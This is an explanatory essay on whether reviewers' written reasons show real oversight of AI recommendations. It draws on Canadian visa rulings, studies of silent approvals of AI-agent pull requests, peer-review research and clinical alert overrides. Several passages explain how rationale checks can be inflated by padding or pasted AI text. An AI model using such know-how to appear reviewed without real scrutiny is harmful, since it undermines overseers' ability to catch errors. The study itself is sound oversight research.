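Three entries in the file of Imran Ilyas, who wanted to visit Canada to explore a business idea, had the same time of 4:47:48 pm, and he argued from this that software had probably made the decision alone. In *Ilyas*, the Federal Court (2025) found no evidence for this and noted that the file gave an officer's identification number. Identical timestamps don't show how long anyone had spent on the file beforehand, and may mean only that the system saved three entries at once.

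Better records might have settled some of these disputes. Every day, the department deletes all the material that Chinook generates, including officers' working notes. The judge in *Mehrara* didn't need this material to decide the case, but warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

#### Judging the reasons or judging the officer

These rulings are limited evidence of whether officers paid attention, because the court reviews the decision, not the officer's state of mind. It presumes that an officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. According to *Mehrara*, an officer's thoughts while deciding are only marginally relevant, if at all. The cases also include only people who were refused and went to court, so they can't show how often officers sign without reading.

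In *Ilyas*, the judge overturned the decision on the officer's written reasons alone. The officer had written that the business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated" without explaining why, although the file contained financial documents and a letter about the applicant's school in Pakistan. The judge sent the application back because he couldn't follow the reasoning. The notes didn't show whether the officer had read the documents, and the judge did not find that the officer had failed to read them. A court can order a new decision on that basis, but an office that wants to discipline a reviewer needs to know what she did.

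The government's lawyers sometimes suggested reasons that the officer might have had but hadn't written down. The judges in *Shaikh* and *Ilyas* refused to consider them, though the judge in *Ilyas* agreed that the suggested reason might have been valid if the officer had given it. The benefits office will face a similar difficulty if it asks a reviewer months later why she approved a case, because she may give a good explanation that she has only just worked out.

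### Programmers who approve without comment

Code review leaves even less text to examine. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, anyone who wants to change a project opens a *pull request*, which the people who run the project merge or reject. AI coding agents now open many of these. OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 in the two months after its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Reviewers don't have to comment on the code. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026), a study of AI-written changes to the files that assemble a program, found that reviewers often accept these changes with just "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

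Reviewers also approve human-written code without comment. Voss, a software blogger, describes a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without comment. Programmers pushed more changes after these approvals than after approvals with comments. Those later changes are useful evidence from outside the reviewers' comments, because they mean that the project took in code the reviewer had not seen when approving. They don't show whether the reviewer had read the earlier version.

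*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) is a large comparison of how AI-written and human-written code gets reviewed. Of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects, 61.4% had no recorded review. The figure is much lower in the projects where the researchers could also examine human-written pull requests. The table covers only those projects, and some of its percentages combine categories that the researchers list separately.

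| | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that give instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Duma and colleagues found that people reviewed AI-written code almost exactly as often as they reviewed each other's, but wrote different comments. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written code told an agent to do something, such as fix a failed test, while such comments were rare on human-written code. A reviewer who gives an instruction may have found the fault by reading the code closely, or may only be passing on an error message. Nearly all other human comments went into a single category, which includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm", because the researchers couldn't separate the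 two reliably. They also warn against treating review counts as a measure of human oversight. A programmer may, for instance, read an agent's code on her own computer before she opens the pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

Some evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-written code when they do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could also mean that the agents needed more attempts to get the code right.

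In *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, GitHub warns readers that they have probably approved agent-written code without realising it, because the tests passed and the code looked clean. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* similarly cites research in which programmers judged code by whether it was readable, seemed plausible or passed its tests, rather than by whether it was correct.

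If nobody examines the code behind a silent approval, the changes that projects accept should be no better than those they reject. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports that 5,015 (69.8%) of 7,191 pull requests by AI agents in popular Python projects had no comments. Projects had accepted or rejected 4,762 of these. The researchers ran automatic checks on each project's code before and after the change, merging rejected changes into a private copy to see what would have happened. Of the changes, 36.9% made the code more complex and only 3.2% made it simpler. Accepted and rejected changes looked so similar that the researchers could not explain the decisions by the quality of the code.

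Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, and 46.6% of its rejected changes added quality problems, compared with 29.8% of its accepted ones. Hasan and colleagues consider the pattern too weak because it doesn't hold for every agent, but the other agents wrote only 205 pull requests between them. With about 200 rejections for Codex, a gap of 17 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance. The silent decisions therefore seem to be somewhat related to code quality. Careful maintainers may have rejected the worse changes without saying why, or maintainers may have rejected changes that failed the projects' automatic tests without looking further.

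## Which features of a rationale suggest that the case was examined?

A rationale's content may be better evidence than its originality that the reviewer examined the case, because she can write a new sentence without opening the file. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office accepts the AI's recommendation to refuse a claim for help with rent, and writes: "The landlord's letter gives 3 March as the end of the tenancy. The applicant's form gives 30 April, but the claim starts in June, so the refusal stands either way."

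Unlike "consistent with policy", this rationale gives details specific to one file, evidence for its conclusion, a point against that conclusion, and statements that a colleague could check. It is also ten times as long. Most people would conclude from these five features that she had opened the file, and they would probably be right, but each feature can mislead.

Researchers have studied such features most thoroughly in scientific peer review, where experts assess a paper and explain their recommendation. Thousands of these reviews are available, and other experts have rated some of them. However, peer reviews are much longer than most rationales. The ratings also concern the quality of the review, and nobody observed how carefully the reviewers read the papers.

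### Lazy thinking in peer reviews

Conferences in computational linguistics warn their reviewers against *lazy thinking*. *LAZYREVIEW* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as dismissing papers based on "superficial heuristics or preconceived notions rather than thorough analysis". A reviewer might call the results "not novel" without naming any earlier work, or ask for more experiments without explaining why the paper needs them. Authors who complained about their reviews at one large conference in 2023 attributed 24.3% of the problems to such shortcuts.

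The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out 1,776 suspicious passages, most of them a single sentence, from the "weaknesses" sections of 684 reviews. Experts then labelled 500 of the passages as one of 16 kinds of lazy thinking, "none" or "not enough information". The most common kind of lazy thinking was an unjustified request for extra experiments.

The experts often disagreed. When two PhD students used the conferences' own guidelines, their agreement on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.31. It rose to 0.38 with fuller descriptions of each kind of lazy reason and to 0.52 with worked examples. New annotators who repeated the exercise scored 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. In the first round, the students mostly agreed on which passages were harmless but disagreed on what was wrong with the others. An office that writes its own list of lazy reasons, such as "insufficient evidence" with no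 mention of the missing document, should expect similar disagreements and keep the list short.

Language models had the same difficulty. With instructions alone, the best model correctly distinguished lazy passages from harmless ones 70% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. After training on the labelled data, the best score was 91% on one set of 50 passages but 76% on another. When the models had to name the kind of lazy thinking, the best score was 59%.

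Even a perfect model would detect only unsupported criticism, which doesn't show that the reviewer failed to read the paper. For example, a specialist may know at once that a result is old but not cite the earlier work. The annotators worked from the reviews and used "not enough information" when a passage made sense only with the paper at hand. The data also covers only criticism, while most perfunctory rationales in an office accept the AI's proposal.

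### Details and evidence

A specific detail in a rationale suggests that the reviewer examined the case, but the detail may have another source. The date of a landlord's letter, for example, could have come from the letter itself, from the AI's summary on the screen, or from a template that fills in names, dates and amounts.

AI can easily generate specific comments, so specificity is weak evidence that a reviewer examined the case. For *PeerCheck* (2026), experienced reviewers compared four reviews of each of 40 papers, one by a person and three by AI. They most often picked a revised AI review as the most specific (45.2%) and the human review as the most faithful (42.5%). Some researchers do treat specificity as a sign of understanding. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a language model rates how well a reviewer understood a paper, partly by whether the comments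 are "detailed and specific to the paper".

Evidence is a stricter requirement than detail, because it has to support a claim. *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) defines *substantiation* as the share of a review's subjective statements that come with evidence. The tenancy rationale makes one claim, that the refusal stands, and supports it with the dates, so its share is 1 out of 1. "Consistent with policy" is a claim with no support, so its share is 0.

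Annotators marked the claims and evidence in 550 peer reviews from four venues. Depending on the venue, reviewers supported 75% to 87% of their criticisms with evidence, but only 27% to 35% of their praise. People evidently feel more need to justify an objection than an agreement. Accepting an AI's recommendation is like praising a paper, so an unsupported approval is normal even from a careful reviewer. An office that measures how often reviewers support their decisions should compare approvals with other approvals. Otherwise, reviewers who rarely override the AI will look careless for that reason alone.

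The share of claims for which a reviewer gives premises doesn't show whether those premises are true, and AI does well on this measure. In *PRISM* (2026), two AI reviewing systems gave premises for 59% and 61% of their claims, compared with 56% for human reviewers.

It also doesn't measure whether the evidence is relevant. "The applicant has two children, so the refusal stands" would count as fully substantiated. In *WarrantScore*, Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by having a language model write out the *warrant*, the unstated assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. Another model then scores how plausible the assumption is. Here the warrant would be something like "people with two children don't qualify", which should get a low score.

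On 50 reviews that experts had rated for substantiation, the share of supported claims correlated at 0.45 with the ratings. Weighting each claim by the model's score for the plausibility of its warrant raised the correlation to 0.69, but random scores raised it to 0.68, so the model's scores contributed almost nothing. On 509 reviews that experts had rated for objectivity, weighting by the model's scores raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.18, compared with 0.09 for random scores. The model's scores helped on this set, but the correlation was still weak.

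### Length

The review's word count predicted the experts' ratings better than the share of supported claims did, with correlations of 0.77 on the smaller set and 0.33 on the larger one. A person who has examined a case has more to report, but readers also tend to be impressed by length itself. Mori and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which experts preferred reviews that the researchers had padded with redundant text. The correlation with length may therefore partly reflect the raters' bias.

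Mori and colleagues tested how padding affects automatic scores by adding a summary of each review to the end of that review. This lengthened 1,000 reviews from an average of 337 words to 572 without adding new content. One existing score, which multiplies the share of supported claims by the word count, rose from 163 to 285, while the share itself rose only from 0.45 to 0.47.

A share is therefore harder to inflate than a count, but in this test it barely differed between reviews that a language model had classed as adequate (0.44) and those it had classed as deficient (0.46). The warrant-weighted share was also hard to inflate by padding, and it was higher in the adequate reviews, though only slightly (0.28 versus 0.23).

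### The other side of the case

The most telling part of the tenancy rationale is probably its mention of the conflicting date on the applicant's form. A reviewer is engaged if what she finds could change her decision, and this reviewer names something that might have changed hers and explains why it didn't. The Canadian judges who reviewed visa refusals drew their strongest conclusions about inattention when an officer had ignored the applicant's main point.

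This feature loses much of its value once a form prompts reviewers for it. Peer review forms commonly require both strengths and weaknesses, so nearly every reviewer lists some of each. If the benefits office added a box for "points in the applicant's favour", reviewers would soon fill it with a standard phrase. Many files also contain no such points, and an honest reviewer would leave the box empty.

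Whether a reviewer's points change with the case is more informative. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) reports that the strengths and weaknesses human reviewers listed varied clearly with the quality of the paper, while AI reviews had much the same structure for good and bad papers. A benefits reviewer who finds exactly one minor objection in every file would look suspicious for the same reason.

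### Agreement with the file

The accuracy of a date in the rationale is some evidence of whether the reviewer looked at the file. In *From Doxa to Logos in Scientific Peer Review*, Arabzadeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a system their company built to check factual claims in peer reviews. A language model extracts the claims from a review, a search program finds the relevant passages in the paper, and another model classifies whether those passages support or contradict each claim. The system highlights the passages so that an editor can check them. The same steps would work for a benefits file if the software searches the original documents and not the AI's summary of them.

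A rationale can be accurate even if no person read the case carefully. In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024), experts found inaccurate summaries of the submitted paper in 0.36% of the segments of human reviews and 0.19% of the segments of AI reviews. Some human reviewers also wrote summaries that were too short or copied from the paper, which the AI never did. However, the AI praised the writing of papers that the human reviewers agreed were hard to follow.

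Some rationales say what the reviewer will do, and the file can show whether she did it. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied doctors in Boston who overrode software warnings about drug interactions. To continue, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, and they most often chose "will monitor as recommended". Among 121 such overrides that were otherwise appropriate, the doctor ordered the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%).

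In another 80 cases, the doctor chose "other" and left the explanation blank. The researchers searched the patients' notes and found a possible reason for 70 of these overrides (87.5%), most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. The reassuring answer, by contrast, was usually untrue. These figures come from the 62 doctors with the highest override rates, and a reason found later may not be the one the doctor had in mind. Still, they suggest that how responsible a reason sounds is a poor basis for scoring it.

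### Curt reasons from clinicians who were right

Hospitals have collected reasons for overriding software for much longer than most organisations have used AI, and many of these reasons are uninformative. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff typed a reason in 13,461 cases, and 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". When pharmacists checked a separate sample of 307 overrides against the patients' records, they judged 79.5% to be appropriate. Because the samples differ, we can't tell how many of the meaningless entries accompanied a good decision. But staff who make mostly sound decisions can evidently still enter a lot of meaningless text when they have to type a reason.

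Other reasons are honest but don't show that the reviewer examined the case. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode a warning about blood pressure in kidney disease 742 times, and in 188 of those cases they selected "will review chart" as the reason. An auditor could read this as an admission that the doctor had not yet examined the case, but postponing the review may have been the right thing to do in the middle of an appointment.

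A rude, uninformative reason can come from someone who has noticed a real problem. The best evidence for this is *Cranky comments*, a study of alerts at a Boston hospital group. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read samples of the free-text reasons for overriding 120 alert rules and checked the complaints against patients' records and the logic of the rules. They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that the alert had appeared at least once when its own logic should have prevented it. Another 13 did not account for something important in the patient's record. These 75 rules were 27% of all the rules active in the system.

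One rule prompted doctors to prescribe a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who weren't taking one. The comments included "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". The rule was indeed faulty, because the software listed carvedilol under a slightly different heading and didn't count it as a beta blocker. Another rule recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, although some were only using it as eye drops. A third reported potassium results as missing whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Correcting that rule cut its alerts from 977 a week to 474.

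The researchers then tried to find faulty rules from the wording of the comments alone. They listed words and punctuation that suggested irritation, and ranked the rules by the share of comments that matched the list. Of the top 20 rules, 16 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random selection. A classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17. Ranking rules by how often people commented, rather than by the tone of the comments, found only 8.

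The comment "You are stupid" would fail every test in this section because it is three words long, gives no details, evidence or opposing consideration, and contains nothing that can be checked against the file. But the reviewer who wrote it had at least disagreed with the software, unlike one who writes "consistent with policy", so curt overrides and curt approvals should be treated differently. Disagreement doesn't guarantee attention either, since clinicians may dismiss alerts from habit. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override doesn't necessarily mean inattention or unsafe care, and may reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision.

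Comments as short as those in Boston, which averaged 25 characters, reveal little about one clinician, but enough of them together reveal a good deal about the software. The Boston group now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts and highlights those that express irritation. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments in a year. For *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts there, and experts rated its summaries as more complete than those of two physicians. An office could summarise its reviewers' objections to the AI in the same way, but it would lose this information if it taught reviewers to write polite, well-structured paragraphs instead of complaints.

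### A matching test

Scoring individual features requires the office to decide in advance what a good rationale contains. It could instead test whether the rationales depend on the cases at all, by hiding which case each one belongs to and asking someone to pair them up again. There seems to be no published version of this test for reviewers' rationales, so the following is a reasoned construction:

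1. The office selects ten of one reviewer's files with the same outcome.
2. It removes names, reference numbers and any text that the form inserted.
3. It shuffles the ten rationales and gives them, with the ten files, to a reader or a language model that hasn't seen them before.
4. The reader assigns each rationale to a different file, and the office counts the correct pairs.

Someone who guesses has a 1 in 10 chance of placing each of the ten rationales correctly, so they would get one pair right on average. They would have about an 8% chance of getting three or more right, and about a 2% chance of getting four or more. Four correct pairs would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rationales contain information about the cases.

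Often the reader can only narrow a rationale down to a few files. If m rationales fit the same m files equally well, the reader will place m × 1/m = 1 of them correctly on average. The expected score is then the number of groups the reader can tell apart.

| The reviewer's ten rationales | Groups | Expected correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with policy" ten times | One group of ten | 1 |
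| Five standard sentences, each used for two files | Five pairs | 5 |
| Six with unique details, four "consistent with policy" | Six single files and one group of four | 7 |
| Ten with unique details | Ten single files | 10 |

The reviewer with five standard sentences, one for each ground of refusal, scores well only because she knows the ground, which the AI's recommendation probably states. If the office chooses ten files with the same ground, her expected score falls to 1. This harder version tests whether the reasons contain details of the individual file, but it is unfair to a reviewer whose ten cases really are alike.

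Ten files are too few to detect small effects. Five batches of ten would let an office recognise a reviewer whose rationales are only slightly easier to match to their files than interchangeable ones. Guessing would produce five correct pairs across those batches on average, and ten or more only about 3% of the time.

Like the Mantel test, this test wrongly gives a low score to a careful reviewer who writes the same three words on ten easy files, and a high score to a reviewer who pastes in the AI's explanations.

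The office could deal with pasting by deleting everything in the rationale that also appears in the AI's output and matching only what remains. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) applies a similar method to peer reviews, scoring each by the information it shares with other reviews of the same paper. When the researchers discounted the strengths and weaknesses that a paper's authors had already stated, human reviewers scored higher than any of the AI models. The researchers suggest that people leave out minor or already stated points because writing takes effort. If so, a short rationale may omit most of what the reviewer noticed.

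Deleting the overlap would also leave nothing to match for an engaged reviewer who checked the AI's explanation, agreed and repeated it.

### The text or the process behind it

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which an AI system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers. A second language model then rated the reviews on several criteria, including "the apparent effort that went into the review". This criterion comes close to measuring directly how the reviews were produced, but the second model didn't have the papers and wasn't told that the reviews came from an AI, so it could rate effort only from the text.

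The organisers report no results for effort. They used the second model's output to find other problems, checked the flagged reviews by hand, and discovered several papers that revealed their authors' identities. The effort ratings would have been a useful control, because no human reviewer had made any effort and each review had cost less than a dollar. A high rating would have shown that a model can give a high effort rating when there was no effort. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews 0.48 points more thorough than human ones on a five-point scale. They may well have been right about the text, since the system also found many errors that the researchers had planted in papers.

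Asking a model for several separate ratings may not help much. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 3,563 peer reviews on nine qualities that were supposed to be distinct, but its scores mostly reflected one general impression of how analytical each review looked. The scores did separate AI reviews from human ones, but on qualities that language models imitate fluently. If an office asks a model to rate specificity, evidence and balance, the three scores could likewise reflect a single impression.

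Arabzadeh and colleagues had experts rate more than 700 reviews on 13 qualities. Simple statistical models, using features such as vocabulary and how often the reviewer hedged, matched the experts better than GPT-4o and other language models did. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect match would only reproduce the experts' opinion of the text.

Purkayastha and colleagues showed that the text of a review can improve without a new review of the paper. They asked PhD students to revise 50 peer reviews, not to review the papers again. Some rewrites were made with the conference guidelines alone, and others with labels for lazy thinking as well. Judges considered the rewrites made with labels better justified than the originals in 85% of comparisons, and better than the rewrites made with guidelines alone in 70%. A benefits reviewer could likewise improve a rationale after a complaint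 without reopening the file.

A feature of a rationale is evidence that the reviewer examined the case only to the extent that it is hard to produce otherwise. The best evidence is a detail relevant to the decision that the file confirms and the AI's output doesn't contain. The date on the applicant's form would qualify if the AI had mentioned only the landlord's letter. Many careful rationales will contain no such detail, because the AI has often already listed everything that matters. It is unknown how many careful reviewers this standard would miss. An office could find out only by using cases where it has other evidence of what the reviewer noticed, such as cases with seeded errors.

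## Does having to write a reason change what reviewers do?

People may examine a case more carefully if they know they will have to explain their decision. If so, requiring written reasons could improve oversight even in an office that can't tell good reasons from bad ones. Experiments partly support this, but a badly designed requirement can discourage reviewers from challenging the AI.

### A test with deliberately flawed suggestions

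The most direct test took place in a university data science course. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students 20 minutes to draft a short proposal for analysing educational data. A language model then offered each student eight suggestions for revising the draft, four of them deliberately flawed. One cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit the assignment.

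The researchers assigned students to groups at random. In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. In another, 64 students did the same but also had to write a brief reason for every decision, including acceptances. Both groups saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
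| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time of students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time of the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions. They also accepted slightly more sound ones, but that difference could easily be chance. Fewer of them accepted every suggestion, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.068).

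Another 62 students could accept all eight suggestions with a single choice, as many commercial writing tools allow. About 32% did so, and almost the same share of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately accepted all eight. An office that replaces an "approve all" button with a separate button for each item may therefore gain very little.

Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took about 22 seconds longer per decision. That would add about 15 minutes to the forty files in the benefits office. Suppose the office saw the same effect across 10,000 AI recommendations, of which 2% were wrong. Reviewers who wrote reasons would approve 82 of the 200 wrong recommendations instead of 130. The extra work would take about 61 hours, or an hour and a quarter for each additional error caught. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people miss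 a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and half of the suggestions the students reviewed were flawed.

The times also show why dwell time is a poor measure of attention. Students who accepted everything and typed eight reasons took 123 seconds, about as long as students who chose selectively without typing anything, so the two groups would seem equally careful if judged by time alone.

### What the students wrote

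Many of the reasons were superficial. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often wrote a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, for example that extra evidence is always good, without asking whether this evidence suited their proposal. Some repeated the benefits the AI had claimed. Students who accepted all eight suggestions typically wrote short reasons and sometimes reused the same one several times.

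Some students repeated the same reason while accepting everything, but others correctly rejected every flawed suggestion and wrote "Not really necessary" each time. The second group may have judged each suggestion carefully and seen no point in elaborating, or may have turned down anything that looked like extra work. Software that flagged repeated text would have flagged both groups.

Students' responses to the made-up theory show that a correct decision can rest on a poor reason. Only 14 of the 64 students wrote that something was factually wrong with the theory. Another 18 rejected it only because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant. Those who objected to the contradiction might well have rejected a genuine theory for the same reason. The approval log would record 32 correct rejections, and only the written reasons show that more than half of these students had apparently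 not noticed that the theory was wrong. This is a real advantage of collecting reasons, but it helps the office judge a reviewer's understanding more than her attention, since many of those 18 students had evidently read the suggestion.

Tao and colleagues conclude that having to state a reason improved the students' decisions. They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because writing also takes time and students may take the request for a reason as a hint that something is wrong. A hint alone should have made students more suspicious of sound suggestions too, but they weren't more suspicious of those. Extra time remains a plausible explanation. A better test would give another group an equally long writing task that didn't involve evaluating the suggestions.

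The students were judging advice about a text they had just drafted, an advantage few office reviewers have, yet they accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions. Tao and colleagues suspect that requiring reasons mostly helps people who already know enough to recognise a mistake. They couldn't test this because the survey was anonymous and they hadn't measured what each student knew beforehand.

### When accountability improves thinking

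The survey was anonymous, so no student could be made to defend their answers. The benefit therefore probably came from writing, or from the time it took, and not from fear of criticism. A reviewer's rationale, however, usually has her name on it, and a manager, an auditor or an applicant's lawyer may read it. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself to others *accountability* and have studied it for decades.

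Having to justify a decision can reduce bias, make no difference or make bias worse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when each of these happens in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. According to Wilkins's (2019) summary of that review, in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, accountability usually helped most when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, and when they didn't know what their audience thought. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must also respect the audience and must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

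Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested why timing and audience matter. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions on a rating scale, and half did so afterwards.

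Trained scorers then rated the complexity of each person's text from 1 to 7. A text that considered only one side of an issue scored 1, and one that recognised at least two perspectives without connecting them scored 3.

| Expected audience | Wrote thoughts before giving an opinion | Wrote thoughts after giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
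| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people's thinking more complex only when they wrote before committing to an opinion and didn't know what the audience thought. These people seem to have anticipated objections from several directions. Accountable people who had already given an opinion wrote simpler, more one-sided texts than people who expected no audience, apparently because they were looking for arguments to defend themselves.

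People who knew the audience's views and wrote first tended to move towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, the average opinion was 5.49 when people expected a liberal listener, 4.37 when they expected a conservative one, and 4.80 when they expected no listener.

If reviewers behave similarly, the order of the boxes on a form matters. A reviewer who clicks "approve" and then has to explain why will look for reasons to approve. If she has to write down what she found before she can click, she can still change her mind. The order also affects what an auditor can infer. A rationale that mentions no evidence against the decision may look careless when the actual cause is that the reviewer had to write it after deciding.

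The experiment differs from office work, though. Political opinions have no correct answer, so the experiment measured the complexity of people's thinking, not its accuracy. Even the highest average complexity score was only 2.05 out of 7. The participants' notes were also confidential, whereas a reviewer writes her rationale for other people to read.

An unknown audience is hard to arrange at work because, as Wilkins points out, people usually know who will judge them, such as their managers. A benefits reviewer whose manager has praised the AI and set a target for clearing the backlog can guess which decisions the manager will like. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation of a meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

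What reviewers are held accountable for also matters. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter about intelligence analysts, contrasts *process accountability*, which judges people on how they reached a conclusion, with *outcome accountability*, which judges them on whether they were right. Requiring a written reason is a form of process accountability. Supporters of process accountability argue that blaming people for outcomes they couldn't control is unfair. Critics warn that it can turn into "bureaucratic rituals", in which people put their effort into convincing superiors that they were rigorous.

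People can game outcome accountability as well. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, and who manipulated the timing of shipments to produce the increase. A reviewer whose bonus depended on the number of errors she corrected might start changing trivial wording to raise her count. An office that wants to reward accuracy also has to know which AI outputs were wrong, and it usually doesn't.

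### Accountability and automated aids

Experiments with automated aids come closer to a reviewer's job, although they mostly involve simulated flying. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, shows how strong automation bias can be without added accountability. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Those with the aid knew that it sometimes failed and that the other instruments were always right.

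On six occasions, the aid failed to announce an event. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, so doubting a system in general evidently doesn't make people check it in a particular case.

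Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins reports that these participants made fewer errors of both types, whether missing events because the aid was silent or following its bad advice.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

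Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied trained pilots in airline-style "glass cockpits", where screens and computers replace most dials. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

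Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for the safety of a flight, so an experimenter's instructions add little. Benefits reviewers are also professionals who answer for their work, so a new reason box may affect them less than it affected students in a classroom. Wilkins also notes that most experiments on accountability are short and that nobody knows how long the effects last. A reviewer may think hard about her first few reasons but eventually write them from habit.

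### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best-known field evidence comes from a trial by Meeker, Linder and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2016. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. The researchers wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as colds.

At some practices, software prompted clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for such an infection to type a justification. The software put it in the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If a clinician left the box empty, the software noted there that the clinician had given no justification. Clinicians who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything.

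The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% at practices with this requirement. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% at the control practices, so other factors caused much of the improvement. The researchers credited the requirement with a reduction of 7.0 percentage points beyond the control group's.

The benefit faded once the requirement ended. In a 2017 follow-up by Linder and colleagues, prescribing at these practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the following year, while it fell from 14.2% to 11.8% at the control practices. The requirement seems to have worked while it was in force without creating a lasting habit. This suggests that a few months of required written reasons would not permanently train an office's reviewers.

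The trial doesn't show that clinicians examined patients more carefully. Some may have reconsidered the diagnosis when the box appeared, and others may have cancelled the prescription to avoid typing or leaving an embarrassing note. Either response was good for patients, because the guidelines advised against these prescriptions. Making an option more troublesome will improve decisions whenever that option is usually wrong, even if nobody thinks harder.

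### When only overrides need a reason

Many AI systems make it harder to override a recommendation than to approve it. If a reviewer can approve with one click but has to explain an override, the extra work falls on the decision that would correct an AI error.

A simple model shows how this could affect her. Let q be the probability, in her own estimate, that the AI is wrong. Let B be the number of minutes of work that she would accept in order to get the case right, and c the number of minutes it takes to write the reason. If only overrides need one, she will override when

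qB − c > (1 − q)B

which is the same as

q > 1/2 + c / (2B)

Suppose getting a case right is worth 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, and she has to write a reason only when she overrides the AI. If the reason takes five minutes, she will override only when she is more than 62.5% sure that the AI is wrong. If it takes 15 minutes, she has to be more than 87.5% sure, and at 20 minutes she will never override. If accepting the AI's answer requires an equally long reason, she will override whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right.

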